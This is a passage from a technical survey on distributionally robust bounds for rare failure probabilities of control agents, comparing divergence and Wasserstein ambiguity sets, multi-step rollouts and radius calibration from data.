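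*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that uncertainty about the tail does more harm in heavy-tailed problems. It examines how the estimated probability that a sum of n independent inputs exceeds a high level changes when each input's distribution is cut off at some point u, which is in effect what using a finite sample does. With power-law inputs, the sum usually exceeds the level because one input is very large. If u is too low to allow an input that large, the estimate misses nearly all of the true probability. This happens whenever u is below roughly the required excess divided by √(log n), and the excess grows in proportion to n if the level does. With light-tailed inputs, the sum exceeds the level through a small shift in every input, and a cut-off that grows like log n is enough to make the error negligible.

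The two results are compatible because they measure different gaps. Deo compares the worst case with the nominal value to show how much an ambiguity set of a given size inflates the answer. The other work compares an estimate with the truth to show how wrong the estimate can be when tail data are missing. A Wasserstein bound greatly inflates the answer for light-tailed sums, where the actual error is small and little protection is needed, but inflates it only moderately for heavy-tailed sums, where the error is large.

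This reassurance about light tails depends on failures building up from many inputs. In the threshold example, a single normal disturbance causes the failure, and cutting off its distribution at a point below the threshold gives an estimated failure probability of zero. The kind of error also matters. Raising the scale of the disturbance by 10 percent multiplies the failure probability by 1.33 for the power law, but for the normal disturbance by nearly 8 when p is one in a million and by 25 when p is one in a billion.

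### Are the bounds too conservative?

The bound of 420 in a million is calculated correctly, although it looks absurdly high next to the true failure probability of 1.8 in a billion. Some model in the Kullback-Leibler ball has a failure probability of exactly 420 in a million. For every other exact bound in the table, models in the set either reach the bound or come arbitrarily close to it. Anyone who thinks a bound is too high therefore has to identify which models should not be in the set.

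The extremal models can be unrealistic. At the higher threshold, the worst model in the order-2 Wasserstein ball moves all the disturbances that nominally fall between 3.0 and 6.0 to precisely 5.998, which no real sensor would do. Excluding such models has limited benefit, because more plausible models in the ball can also have high failure rates. Suppose that 48 readings in 100,000 come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 5, and the rest follow the nominal model. This error distribution is smooth, symmetric and unrelated to the agent. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal model is below 0.005, so it belongs to the ball. Its failure probability is 55 in a million, which is about an eighth of the bound and 30,000 times the failure rate of the model with the shifted mean. A thousand readings would probably contain none from the wide component.

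The slow decline of the Kullback-Leibler bound can also be realistic. The earlier sensor, with one reading in 10,000 from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, fails 6.7 times in a million at the lower threshold and 2.3 times in a million at the higher one. Its failure rate falls by a factor of about 3 rather than 1,000, close to the bound's factor of 2.1. The Rényi set with all orders excludes this sensor, whose failure rate at the higher threshold is 1,200 times the set's bound of 1.9 in a billion.

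Deo and Murthy note that N observations cannot establish a failure probability below 1/N unless the analyst assumes something about the distribution. In their transport example with 1,000 observations, designs optimised on the raw sample never achieved a true failure probability below one in a thousand, however strict the target. A tight bound below that level therefore depends on an assumption about the distribution. Anyone who calls a bound too conservative is making a claim about the distribution's actual tail, and that claim needs support from physics, from experience with similar devices or from a much larger sample.

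### Divergences matched to an extrapolated tail

Deo's sets depend on such an assumption, namely that the extrapolated tail has the true shape. He keeps the distribution of the data up to an intermediate level v, exceeded with probability β₀. Beyond v he extrapolates with one of two formulas:

P(X > t) = β₀ (t/v)^(−γ) for a power law

log P(X > t) = log(β₀) · (t/v)^γ for a light tail

Deo estimates v and the exponent γ from the data. Around this nominal model he places an f-divergence ball with a rapidly growing function such as f(s) = exp(s − 1) − s. The two-outcome equation then gives an inflation factor of about 1 + log(r/p), which grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Deo proves that, as outcomes get rarer, the ratio of the worst-case tail risk to the true one tends to 1 for light tails, and the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1 for power laws. The result holds uniformly over a range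 of radii and intermediate levels, so neither needs fine tuning. Some common distributions, such as the lognormal, satisfy neither tail assumption.

In the running example, a ball of this kind excludes the true model, which only shifts the mean by 0.1, however large its radius. The true model's likelihood ratio grows exponentially in x, and the divergence takes the exponential of that ratio, so it is infinite. The problem comes from disturbances dozens of standard deviations out, and it disappears if both models are truncated at 10. The divergence is then 0.0051, and a ball of that radius gives q = 9.5 in a million at the lower threshold and 16 in a billion at the higher one. These bounds are far below those for chi-square and still hold for the true model.

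The extrapolation is a greater concern. If the engineer knows that a standard normal disturbance exceeds 3.09 once in a thousand times, and also knows the correct exponent, γ = 2, the second formula puts the one-in-a-million level at 4.37 instead of 4.75. The error in the disturbance size, which is what Deo's guarantee concerns, is 8 percent. But the formula puts the probability of exceeding 4.753 at 8 in 100 million, which is 12 times too low. A radius of 0.1 raises this to 1.2 in a million, just enough to cover the nominal value of one in a million, so nearly all of the worst-case inflation goes toward correcting the extrapolation error in the nominal model.

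The same distinction explains why polynomial divergences look milder in Deo's results than in the table above. For a normal nominal model, he shows that the worst-case tail average over a chi-square ball is eventually only √2 times the nominal one. But the factor by which the same ball inflates the failure probability grows without limit, because a moderate change in the size of a rare disturbance corresponds to a huge change in its probability.

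His experiments concern tail averages. When the tail was known exactly, the worst case over the calibrated set was 1.1 times the true average of the worst 1 percent of losses for a power law, and 1.2 times for a light tail. A chi-square ball around the same nominal model gave 1.9 and 1.4 times the true average. A chi-square ball around a fitted normal model gave only 0.3 and 0.7 times, so the bound from a large set can still be too low if the model at its center has the wrong tail.

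The calibrated bound exceeded the true value in more than 95 percent of repeated samples of 500 losses. This share fell to between 87 and 93 percent when each power-law loss had a 10 percent chance of being replaced with a lognormal one. The bound from an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 around the raw sample exceeded the true value only 60 to 70 percent of the time, which shows that even a set whose bounds loosen quickly as failures get rarer can give bounds that are too low if its radius is small. On the Danish fire claims, the calibrated bound was at least as high as the benchmark from the full data set in 26 of 30 subsamples. The reported results cover levels from the worst 3 percent of losses to the worst 0.1 percent, so they provide little evidence about events as rare as one in a billion.

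Jin and colleagues also match the divergence to the nominal tail, choosing f so that the worst-case risk stays finite. They warn against restricting the divergence too much, since a cap on the likelihood ratio excludes the heavier tails that are often the real threat in finance.

### Convex tails, known margins and moment limits

Other remedies drop the radius and describe the tail directly. In *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, Lam and Mottet (2015) assume only that the density is convex beyond some point a, which holds for all the common parametric families once a is far enough out. They use data below a to estimate the density and its slope at a, and the total probability beyond a. They prove that either the worst-case tail density has at most three straight pieces, or a sequence of such densities approaches the worst case as the last piece grows longer and flatter.

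In the running example, this assumption keeps the bound from shrinking to zero as the threshold rises. Suppose the density is standard normal up to 3, where its value is 0.00443 and its slope is −0.0133, and the probability beyond 3 is 0.00135. A convex density can fall no faster than a straight line with that slope. The line reaches zero at 3.33, and the area under it from 3 to 3.33 is 0.00074. The remaining probability of 0.00061 can lie in a low, nearly flat stretch that extends arbitrarily far. The worst-case failure probability is therefore 0.00061 at both thresholds, and at any other threshold above 3.33.

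Convexity helps more when the failure set is bounded. If the agent fails only when X lies between 4 and 5, the worst-case failure probability is 260 in a million, compared with a nominal value of 31 in a million. Lam and Mottet use the same interval in an example where none of 200 observations falls in the range of interest. They concede that their bounds can be too pessimistic and recommend them for small samples, where any valid method has to be somewhat pessimistic.

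*A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) covers convex and merely decreasing densities, and stresses the conditions at the cut-off. Without them, the worst density can be unrealistically pessimistic. In the example, removing the limit on the slope lets the density fall steeply right after 3, and the bound rises from 0.00061 to the full tail probability of 0.00135. The convex set includes sensors with wide normal glitches, which the Rényi set excluded, but it rules out a sensor that sometimes gets stuck at one large value, because this would put a bump in the tail.

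Sometimes the engineer knows the distribution of each disturbance well but not how the disturbances depend on each other. Deo and Murthy show that fixing the separate distributions is enough to make costs grow at the right rate, but the dependence can still have a large effect on the failure probability. Suppose an agent fails when the sum of two standard normal errors exceeds 6.72. The probability of failure is one in a million if the errors are independent and about 390 in a million if they are always equal, and no form of dependence can raise it above 780 in a million. Raising the threshold to 9.8, an increase of less than half, is enough to meet the target of one in a million under every form of dependence.

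Moment limits that involve only the mean and variance assume less, so their bounds are weaker. With mean 0 and variance 1, the highest possible probability of exceeding c is 1/(1 + c²), or 0.042 at the lower threshold and 0.027 at the higher one. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* lets the moments vary within intervals, which adds a few variables and linear constraints to the optimisation. This hardly increased computing time in the paper's simplest example, though larger systems may be slower.

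Assumptions about higher moments give much tighter bounds. If the 22nd moment is no larger than that of a standard normal variable, Markov's inequality bounds the failure probability at 18 in a million for the lower threshold. The same assumption about the 36th moment gives a bound of 22 in a billion for the higher one. But the 36th moment of a standard normal variable comes mostly from values near 6 and −6, so, as with the high Rényi orders, the assumption is about disturbances that the data do not contain.

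## Disturbances that act over many time steps

A rollout contains one disturbance per time step, so a small error in the disturbance model can recur a thousand times in one episode. An ambiguity set for the whole sequence must be large enough to cover all of these errors together. For example, if a rollout has 1,000 disturbances that are independent and standard normal under the nominal model, and the true model adds a constant bias of 0.1 to each, then each step has the same error as in the threshold example.

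### Growth with the number of steps

The Kullback-Leibler divergence adds up across steps. If the nominal model P draws the disturbances independently from P₁, …, Pₙ, every alternative model Q satisfies the chain rule

D(Q‖P) = Σ E_Q[ D( Q_t(· | past) ‖ P_t ) ]

where Q_t(· | past) is the distribution of disturbance t under Q, given the earlier disturbances. *De Finetti-Style Results for Wishart Matrices* (2021) gives the rule in this form, which allows the steps to depend on each other under Q. If they are independent under Q as well, the rule reduces to a plain sum of the divergences at each step, which is the version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The biased model therefore has a divergence of 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. *Concentration without Independence via Information Measures* (2023) points out a useful consequence: a limit on the conditional divergence at every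 step implies a limit for the whole sequence.

Rényi divergences also add across independent steps, so D_a is 5a for the biased model. When the steps depend on each other under Q, the per-step limits still sum to a valid limit for the whole sequence, provided each one holds for every possible past and not just on average.

For the chi-square divergence and independent steps, the quantity 1 + χ² multiplies:

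1 + χ²(Q‖P) = Π ( 1 + χ²(Q_t‖P_t) )

A divergence of 0.01005 per step becomes e¹⁰ − 1, or about 22,000, after 1,000 steps.

*A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences* (2026) studies which f-divergences of a sequence can be determined from the divergences of its independent steps. This is possible for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, its reversed form and the Hellinger divergences, a family that includes chi-square, but not for total variation. For example, a bias of 0.1 and a sensor that returns a nominally impossible reading in 4 percent of steps both have a total variation distance of 0.04 per step, but after 10 steps the distance is 0.13 for the bias and 0.33 for the sensor.

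How a Wasserstein distance grows over many steps depends on how the metric combines the steps. With the Euclidean distance between sequences, squared order-2 distances add, so the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, from 0.1 for one step to 3.16 for 1,000. If the metric counts only the largest move at any step, the order-infinity distance stays at 0.1 however long the episode lasts.

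The larger the accumulated divergence, the easier it is to detect the error from the record of one episode. The average of 1,000 disturbances has a standard error of 0.032, so a bias of 0.1 is about three standard errors. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) extends the addition rule to infinite sequences. For a constant bias, the sum is infinite, and an infinitely long record would identify the true model with certainty.

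### Two agents with the same nominal risk

The sum agent adds up its disturbances, as a navigation system does when it integrates its errors, and fails when the total of all 1,000 exceeds 150.3. The spike agent fails when any single disturbance exceeds 5.998. Both have a nominal failure probability of one in a million. In the table, each ball is just large enough to contain the biased model.

| Ambiguity set | Radius, 1 step | Radius, 1,000 steps | q, sum agent | q, spike agent |
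|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model, for comparison | | | 0.056 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total variation | 0.040 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.005 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Chi-square | 0.01005 | 22,025 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Rényi, all orders | 0.005a | 5a | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Wasserstein, order 2, Euclidean | 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Wasserstein, order infinity, Euclidean | 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.056 | 0.90 |
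| Wasserstein, order infinity, largest move | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.056 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The large bounds reflect a real danger for the sum agent, because the biases add up to 100, two thirds of the way to the threshold, and the agent fails in more than 5 percent of episodes instead of one in a million. The Rényi bound is only twice the true failure probability for this agent, but about 60,000 times too high for the spike agent, because an f-divergence or Rényi bound is the same for both.

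The worst model in the Kullback-Leibler ball leaves 59 percent of episodes almost unchanged and makes the other 41 percent fail. For the sum agent, the failing episodes have an average bias of about 0.16, which could describe a fleet where two in five vehicles have a badly calibrated sensor. For the spike agent, each failing episode typically contains one reading of about 6 standard deviations among 999 ordinary ones. The chain rule limits only the total divergence, so a model can concentrate all of it in one time step. The Euclidean Wasserstein balls have the same weakness, since they allow a single disturbance to move by 3.16.

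The ranking of the bounds changes with the length of the episode. If p stays at one in a million, the chi-square bound reaches 1 after about 1,380 steps, at which point the Kullback-Leibler bound is 0.55. After about 2,760 steps, or less than five minutes at ten steps per second, the Kullback-Leibler ball contains a model that always fails. The best Rényi order falls from 53 for one step to 1.7 for 1,000 steps, so an order that suits short episodes can give a useless bound for long ones.

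### Failures that get rarer in longer episodes

In some systems p shrinks as the number of steps grows. Atar and colleagues consider a queue that overflows a buffer whose size is proportional to the number of steps, so p falls exponentially. It also falls exponentially for an agent that fails when the average of its disturbances exceeds 0.5. The next table compares 100 steps with 400, again with a true bias of 0.1.

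| | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal p | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| True failure probability | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Rényi bound, all orders | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Kullback-Leibler bound | 0.045 | 0.041 |

The Rényi bound falls at the same exponential rate as the true probability, but the Kullback-Leibler bound levels off at 4 percent. This limit is the divergence per step, 0.005, divided by the growth in log(1/p) per step, 0.125.

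### Counting only the divergence that matters

The divergence between two processes is usually infinite over an unlimited horizon. A common remedy is to divide the divergence by the length of time and use the limiting rate, but this works only for long-run averages, not for the probability of ever failing. *Quantification of Model Uncertainty on Path-Space via Goal-Oriented Relative Entropy* (Birrell, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet, 2019) instead uses only the divergence of the information that determines the outcome, which is never more than the full divergence, by the data-processing inequality.

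If an agent is vulnerable only at one known step, the relevant divergence in the example is 0.005 instead of 5, and the Kullback-Leibler bound drops from 0.41 to 0.00087. The method also helps when episodes end early. Suppose the simulator allows 1,000 steps but the agent finishes after 200 on average. The divergence up to the finish is 200 × 0.005 = 1, which gives a bound of 0.095. However, the average length must hold under the alternative model, and a disturbance that delays the agent also acts over more steps. The bound for the spike agent barely improves, because that agent is vulnerable at every step.

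### A separate ball at each step

The other approach places a ball around the nominal distribution at every step and requires the conditional distribution of each disturbance to lie in it, whatever happened before. By the chain rule, 1,000 Kullback-Leibler balls of radius 0.005 define a subset of the single ball of radius 5 over the whole sequence. This subset excludes models that concentrate their divergence in one step.

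Replacing a single budget with a ball at each step tightens the bound for the spike agent by an amount that depends on the divergence measure. The agent's nominal failure probability at each step is one in a billion. If the ball raises this to s, the worst case over the episode is 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound falls from 0.41 to 0.34 for Kullback-Leibler, from 0.15 to 0.0032 for chi-square, and from 0.11 to 1.9 in a million for the Rényi set with all orders. The Kullback-Leibler bound hardly improves because even a small ball contains models with heavy tails, and the agent now faces such a tail at each of the 1,000 steps.

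For most agents the steps interact, and the worst case requires a calculation backwards in time. Let x be the state of the simulation, including the agent's memory, and let g(x, w) be the next state after disturbance w, including the agent's response. Let V_t(x) be the worst-case probability of failure by the end of the episode, starting from x at step t. It equals 1 if x is already a failure. At the final step T it is 0 for every safe state. For earlier safe states,

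V_t(x) = sup { E_Q[ V_{t+1}( g(x, w) ) ] : Q in U_t }

where U_t is the ball at step t. The worst-case failure probability q is V₀ at the starting state.

Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, develops this recursion as a game between a controller, which maximises the probability of staying safe, and an opponent that chooses the disturbance distributions. Testing a finished agent is simpler, because only the opponent still has choices to make. Yang uses sets defined by moments. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, use Wasserstein balls around a nominal distribution with finitely many outcomes w₁, …, w_M and probabilities p₁, …, p_M. Written for failure instead of safety, their dual formula for one step of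 order k and radius r is

V_t(x) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ rᵏ + Σ pᵢ sup over w of [ V_{t+1}( g(x, w) ) − λ d(w, wᵢ)ᵏ ] }

For a Kullback-Leibler ball, the step is the entropic value-at-risk of V_{t+1}.

The recursion's use is limited by the computation it requires. It needs a value of V at every state, and a grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has a trillion states. Chen and colleagues note that the computation grows exponentially with the dimension of the state and, typically, with that of the disturbance. They also propose a less demanding method that uses a barrier certificate, a function that gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe without solving the recursion exactly. Their method for finding one relies on polynomial dynamics, which a system controlled by a neural network policy generally does not have.

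### Disturbances that react to the agent

The recursion takes a separate supremum at every state, so the worst distribution can differ between states. In effect, an opponent observes the agent's state and chooses the most harmful distribution. In Yang's formulation, the opponent knows the history and the controller's current action, but the controller does not know which distribution the opponent has chosen.

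A bias that reacts to earlier disturbances can raise the failure probability more than a constant bias of the same size. For example, an agent that fails when its 1,000 disturbances add up to more than 154.7 in either direction again has a nominal failure probability of one in a million. A constant bias of 0.1 raises this probability to 0.042. A bias of the same size that always pushes the running sum away from zero raises it to about 0.053.

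The recursion is exact for "rectangular" sets, which allow any distribution to be chosen from a conditional set after every history. A plain product of separate sets fixes each step's distribution in advance, so it does not justify the recursion, a point that *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) credits to Pichler and Shapiro. For non-rectangular sets inside the same balls, the recursion gives an upper bound that may be loose.

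A single ball over whole sequences is generally not rectangular. *Effective Scenarios in Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) calls such a formulation valid but not automatically time consistent, meaning a plan made at the start may no longer be optimal when the designer recalculates the worst case midway. This matters when designing a controller but not when testing a fixed agent, which has no plan to revise. Disturbances under the worst model in a single Kullback-Leibler ball also depend on the past, since at every step the model gives more weight to disturbances that make an eventual failure more likely.

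Reactive disturbances are realistic when their source responds to the agent or varies with its surroundings. Another driver may brake because the truck has moved closer, and gusts are stronger near the corner of a building. Sensor noise can also depend on the state. In the trucking study, it grows with the distance to the other vehicle, so an error in the noise formula would change the distribution by a different amount at each distance.

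A fixed miscalibration stays the same at every step. Suppose an agent fails when the alternating sum X₁ − X₂ + X₃ − … exceeds 150.3, as a structure might fail when pushes arrive in time with its oscillation. A constant bias cancels out and leaves the failure probability at one in a million. However, the balls at each step also contain a bias that changes sign every time, which raises the failure probability to 0.056. If the engineer knows that the bias is constant, this bound is looser than necessary because it includes an error that cannot happen.

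Chen and colleagues describe their method as conservative when the disturbance distribution is unknown but fixed. Requiring the same distribution at every step would remove this conservatism, but it would join all the steps into one large optimisation problem that they consider intractable. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013) describes the same obstacle for decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities that must be the same at every visit to a state.

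### Errors that persist through an episode

When the nominal model treats noise as independent across time steps, long runs of errors in one direction, like those behind the truck's cut-in collisions, are very unlikely. A real sensor can produce such runs if its mounting is faulty or its temperature drifts slowly.

Suppose that the sensor has a random offset that stays constant during an episode and varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1. The remaining noise is slightly smaller than in the nominal model, so that each reading on its own is exactly standard normal. A histogram of pooled readings from many episodes would therefore match the nominal model. Any two readings in the same episode have a correlation of only 0.01, but the variance of the sum is 11 times the nominal one, and the sum agent fails with probability 0.076 instead of one in a million.

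The Kullback-Leibler divergence of this model over 1,000 steps is 3.8, all of it due to dependence between steps, so the single ball of radius 5 contains the model. Its chi-square divergence is infinite, so no chi-square ball contains it. The separate Kullback-Leibler balls of radius 0.005 also exclude it. The early readings of an episode gradually reveal the offset, and when the offset exceeds 0.1 in size, as it does in about a third of episodes, the conditional distribution of later readings falls outside the ball. An engineer who sets a radius for each step must therefore compare distributions conditional on the past.

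A more direct remedy is to include the offset in the nominal model, drawing it once per rollout and adding independent noise at each step. The ambiguity set then has to cover only errors in the assumed distribution of the offset and in the remaining noise. In this example the nominal failure probability rises to 0.076, so the engineer can see the danger before choosing a radius.

### Carrying a set through the dynamics

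Motion planners often track the distribution of the robot's state instead of the distribution of disturbance sequences. Suppose that the state distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance r_t of a nominal one, and the noise distribution within r_w. If the next state changes by at most L times any change in the current state plus M times any change in the noise, then

r_{t+1} ≤ L r_t + M r_w

The radius, like the Lipschitz constant of the safety margin, stays bounded if L is below 1 and can grow exponentially if L is above 1.

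*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of propagation in a planner for nonlinear robots with unknown noise. Its hardest test is a tractor with a trailer, whose dynamics are a trained neural network with a certified Lipschitz constant of 1.21. The task takes about 90 steps. Since 1.21⁹⁰ is about 28 million, a starting radius of a thousandth of a millimetre would grow to about 28 metres.

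To avoid this, their planner picks a promising point partway along a plan, simulates the robot up to that point with fresh noise samples, and learns a new, small ball around the resulting states. The planner solved all five test problems in every run, while a version without re-learning solved none. In 5,000 simulations of each finished plan, the robot never entered an unsafe state.

Re-learning avoids the growth in radius but requires more samples. Each simulated trajectory uses one fresh noise sample per step, so 1,000 trajectories up to step 60 use 60,000 samples. Bounding very small probabilities takes far more, because the planner adds an allowance for states outside the region where it learned the ball. If none of N test trajectories leaves that region, the allowance is about 10/N at an error probability of 1 in 10,000. Reducing the allowance to one in a million takes about 10 million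 trajectories, or 600 million noise samples at step 60. Figueiredo and colleagues assume that the noise is independent from step to step, which excludes persistent sensor errors.

For linear systems, feedback can keep the sets small. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) study a robot whose controller steers it back towards a planned path. The deviation from the path then has the same distribution whatever the plan, so they learn that distribution once, before planning. Carrying the noise set forward directly from step to step could enlarge it by orders of magnitude, and learning a set at every step would need too much data. Instead, they learn sets at a few steps and bound how far the distribution can drift from those.

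If feedback shrinks the deviation by 10 percent per step, and the noise and the initial deviation have a typical size of 1, the formula from Gracia and colleagues limits further drift to 1.3 after step 20 and to 0.0003 after step 100. A set learned at step 100 can therefore be used for the rest of the episode, however long it is. They also learn separate sets for groups of a few state variables, which often reduces the data and computation by orders of magnitude. The approach requires dynamics that are linear or that feedback can make linear.

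Both planners limit the collision probability at each time step, not over the whole episode. Summing the per-step limits bounds the total, so keeping the total for 90 steps below one in a million this way requires a limit of about one in 90 million per step. If every nominal state is 1 metre from an obstacle, an order-2 ball of radius r metres gives a worst-case collision probability of r² at each step, so the radius can be at most about a tenth of a millimetre.

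*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) changes the controlled system instead of the analysis, by adding an adaptive feedback layer that counteracts the difference between the true and nominal dynamics. The paper proves that, with this layer, the true state distribution stays within a known Wasserstein distance of the nominal one at all times. The guarantee covers the agent together with the added layer, so it does not bound the failure probability of the original agent alone.

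## Choosing the size of the ambiguity set

In the threshold example, each radius equals the exact distance between the nominal and true models, which is known because the example defines both. An engineer with a real sensor has to choose the radius using only recordings, rival models and judgement.

### Wasserstein radii from recordings

Suppose the engineer has N independent recordings of the disturbance and uses them as the nominal model, with probability 1/N each. A concentration inequality gives a limit on how far this model is likely to be from the true distribution. If the engineer uses that limit as the radius, the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with a stated confidence, and the bound on failure probability then holds for every agent and every failure set at once.

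For the order-1 distance, Gracia and colleagues use a radius of the form

r = g + φ √( log(1/β) / (2N) )

Here φ is the width of the range of possible disturbances, β is the permitted probability that the ambiguity set excludes the true model, and g is an upper limit on the average distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from. The second term allows for samples that are farther than average from that distribution. The engineer has to know φ, and it must be finite, so the formula does not apply to unbounded noise.

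If the noise in the threshold example is cut off at 6 standard deviations on either side, φ is 12. With 1,000 recordings and β = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.46. An order-1 ball of that radius around the normal model gives q = 0.15 for an agent whose p is one in a million. The inequality is conservative, since the empirical distribution of 1,000 normal readings is typically about 0.04 from the distribution that generated them, but even a radius of 0.04 gives a q of nearly 0.02.

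The radius shrinks more slowly with the number of recordings, N, when the disturbance has more dimensions. *Uncertain uncertainty in data-driven stochastic optimization* (Chaouach, Boskos and Oomen, 2022) gives explicit constants for disturbances with a bounded range. For three channels, order 1 and 95 percent confidence, the radius is about 17.5 N^(−1/3) times the width of the range. With 1,000 recordings the radius is 1.75 widths, which is useless because no two distributions on a cube can be more than 1.73 widths apart. A million recordings reduce it to 0.175 widths. In d dimensions the rate is N^(−1/d), so halving the radius takes 8 times as much data for three channels and 64 times as much for six.

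Chaouach and colleagues avoid much of this data requirement when groups of channels are independent. They learn a separate ball for each group and admit only models in which the groups are independent. The rate then depends on the largest group, so splitting six channels into two groups of three reduces the factor from 64 to 8. The nominal model also changes to include every combination of a recorded value from one group with a recorded value from another. If the groups are dependent, the true model lies outside the set regardless of the number of recordings.

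Figueiredo and colleagues do not need to know the range. They divide the region where an initial batch of samples fell into a few cells, count how many fresh samples land in each, and compute exact binomial limits on each cell's probability. They then use an optimiser to find the largest Wasserstein distance between the distribution that puts each cell's share of the fresh samples at its centre and any distribution that satisfies those limits. For rare failures, however, their allowance for samples outside the region determines how many samples they need.

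### Why raw data cannot anchor an f-divergence ball

The empirical distribution of a finite set of recordings puts all its probability on the recorded values. If the true distribution has a density, it gives those values zero probability. The likelihood ratio between the two distributions is then undefined, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) points out that the true distribution may never be in the ball, however large the radius.

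One way out is to sort the readings into k bins. For large n, twice the sample size times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and observed bin frequencies follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten bins and 1,000 readings, this gives a 95 percent radius of 0.0085. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) also gives an inequality that holds at every sample size,

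Pr( D > r ) ≤ (n + 1)ᵏ exp(−n r)

where D is the divergence of the observed frequencies from the true ones. For the same ten bins it requires a radius of 0.072, more than eight times as large.

Neither radius constrains where the readings lie inside a bin. If the last bin contains everything above 3 and the agent fails above 4.753, the worst model puts all of that bin's probability above 4.753, so q is at least 0.00135. Giving the failing values their own bin removes this problem but leaves a bin that almost never receives a reading. van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, trace the particular difficulty of estimating a distribution in this divergence to outcomes with probability below roughly log(k/β)/n. With ten bins (k = 10) and 95 percent confidence (β = 0.05), an outcome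 with a probability of one in a million is below that level until n reaches about 5 million.

The alternative is to fit a smooth distribution to the data and centre the ball on it, as Birrell and colleagues did with battery lifetimes. The radius must then cover the error in the fitted distribution, including in the tail.

### A radius for one failure probability

A bound on one agent's failure probability holds if some model in the ball fails at least as often as the true model, even if the ball doesn't contain the true model. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls the smallest radius that achieves this with the required confidence the certificate radius, and proves that it never exceeds the radius needed for coverage. The certificate radius can be far smaller. In the threshold example, a Kullback-Leibler ball contains the true model once its radius reaches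 0.005, but its q reaches the true failure probability at a radius of 0.00000017. However, finding this smaller radius requires already knowing the failure probability.

Empirical likelihood is a way to calibrate for one quantity from data. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, considers only models that reweight the recorded values, and limits their divergence from equal weights to

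r = 1.92/n

The constant is half the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution. The distribution has one degree of freedom because there is one quantity to estimate, however many values the disturbance can take. If the disturbance has a density, the ball contains the true model with probability zero, but the range of expected losses over the ball still contains the true expected loss about 95 percent of the time.

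Lam compares the two radii on a newsvendor's expected loss, estimated from 30 observations of demand. With a radius large enough for coverage, the range contained the true value in more than 99 percent of 1,000 repetitions. With the one-quantity radius, it did so in 94 to 95 percent, as intended, which is about the same as the textbook interval based on the central limit theorem. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) extends the calibration from one divergence to all smooth f-divergences. A designer who compares many candidate agents on the same data needs a larger radius, and Lam derives one that covers all of them at once.

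The calibration is exact only in the limit of many observations, and a rare failure requires very many before the calibration is accurate. For example, if an agent fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4.753, 99.9 percent of samples of 1,000 readings will contain no failures. Reweighting the readings cannot create a failure, so q is 0 at every radius for those samples.

Allowing models that put probability on unrecorded values only partly fixes this. If no reading fails, the largest failure probability in the ball is q = 1 − exp(−r), which is 0.0019 for r = 1.92/1000. But an agent with that failure probability has a 15 percent chance of showing no failure in 1,000 readings, so the bound falls well short of its nominal 95 percent confidence. Restoring that confidence requires a radius of log(20)/n, or about 3.0/n, and q then equals the ordinary binomial upper limit for zero failures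 in n trials, which can be computed without an ambiguity set.

The bootstrap, which resamples the recordings, fails for the same reason. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* reports that with heavy-tailed inputs, the bootstrap vastly understates the uncertainty even when the number of recordings approaches 1/p. Extrapolating the tail with extreme-value theory helped somewhat but introduced its own bias.

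### How many readings a rare failure takes

The Kullback-Leibler radius that keeps the inflation factor at c follows from the two-outcome equation. For small p and q = cp,

r ≈ p (c log c − c + 1)

With c = 10 and p equal to one in a million, the radius is 0.000014. A calibration with r = 1.92/n reaches that radius at n = 137,000 readings. The number of readings needed grows in proportion to 1/p, so a p of one in a billion requires 137 million.

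The 1/n radius gives true coverage if the engineer knows everything about the distribution except one parameter. Suppose the disturbance is normal with standard deviation 1, and n readings have a mean of 0. The 95 percent limits on the true mean are then ±1.96/√n. The table shows the largest radius that keeps q at or below ten in a million, and the number of readings needed for a ball of that radius to contain the normal distribution for every mean within those limits.

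| Ambiguity set | Largest radius with q ≤ 10p | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order infinity | 0.49 | 17 |
| Rényi, all orders | 0.105a | 19 |
| Chi-square | 0.000081 | 47,000 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.000014 | 137,000 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.0011 | 3.5 million |
| Total variation | 0.000009 | 7.5 billion |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.0000029 | 440 billion |

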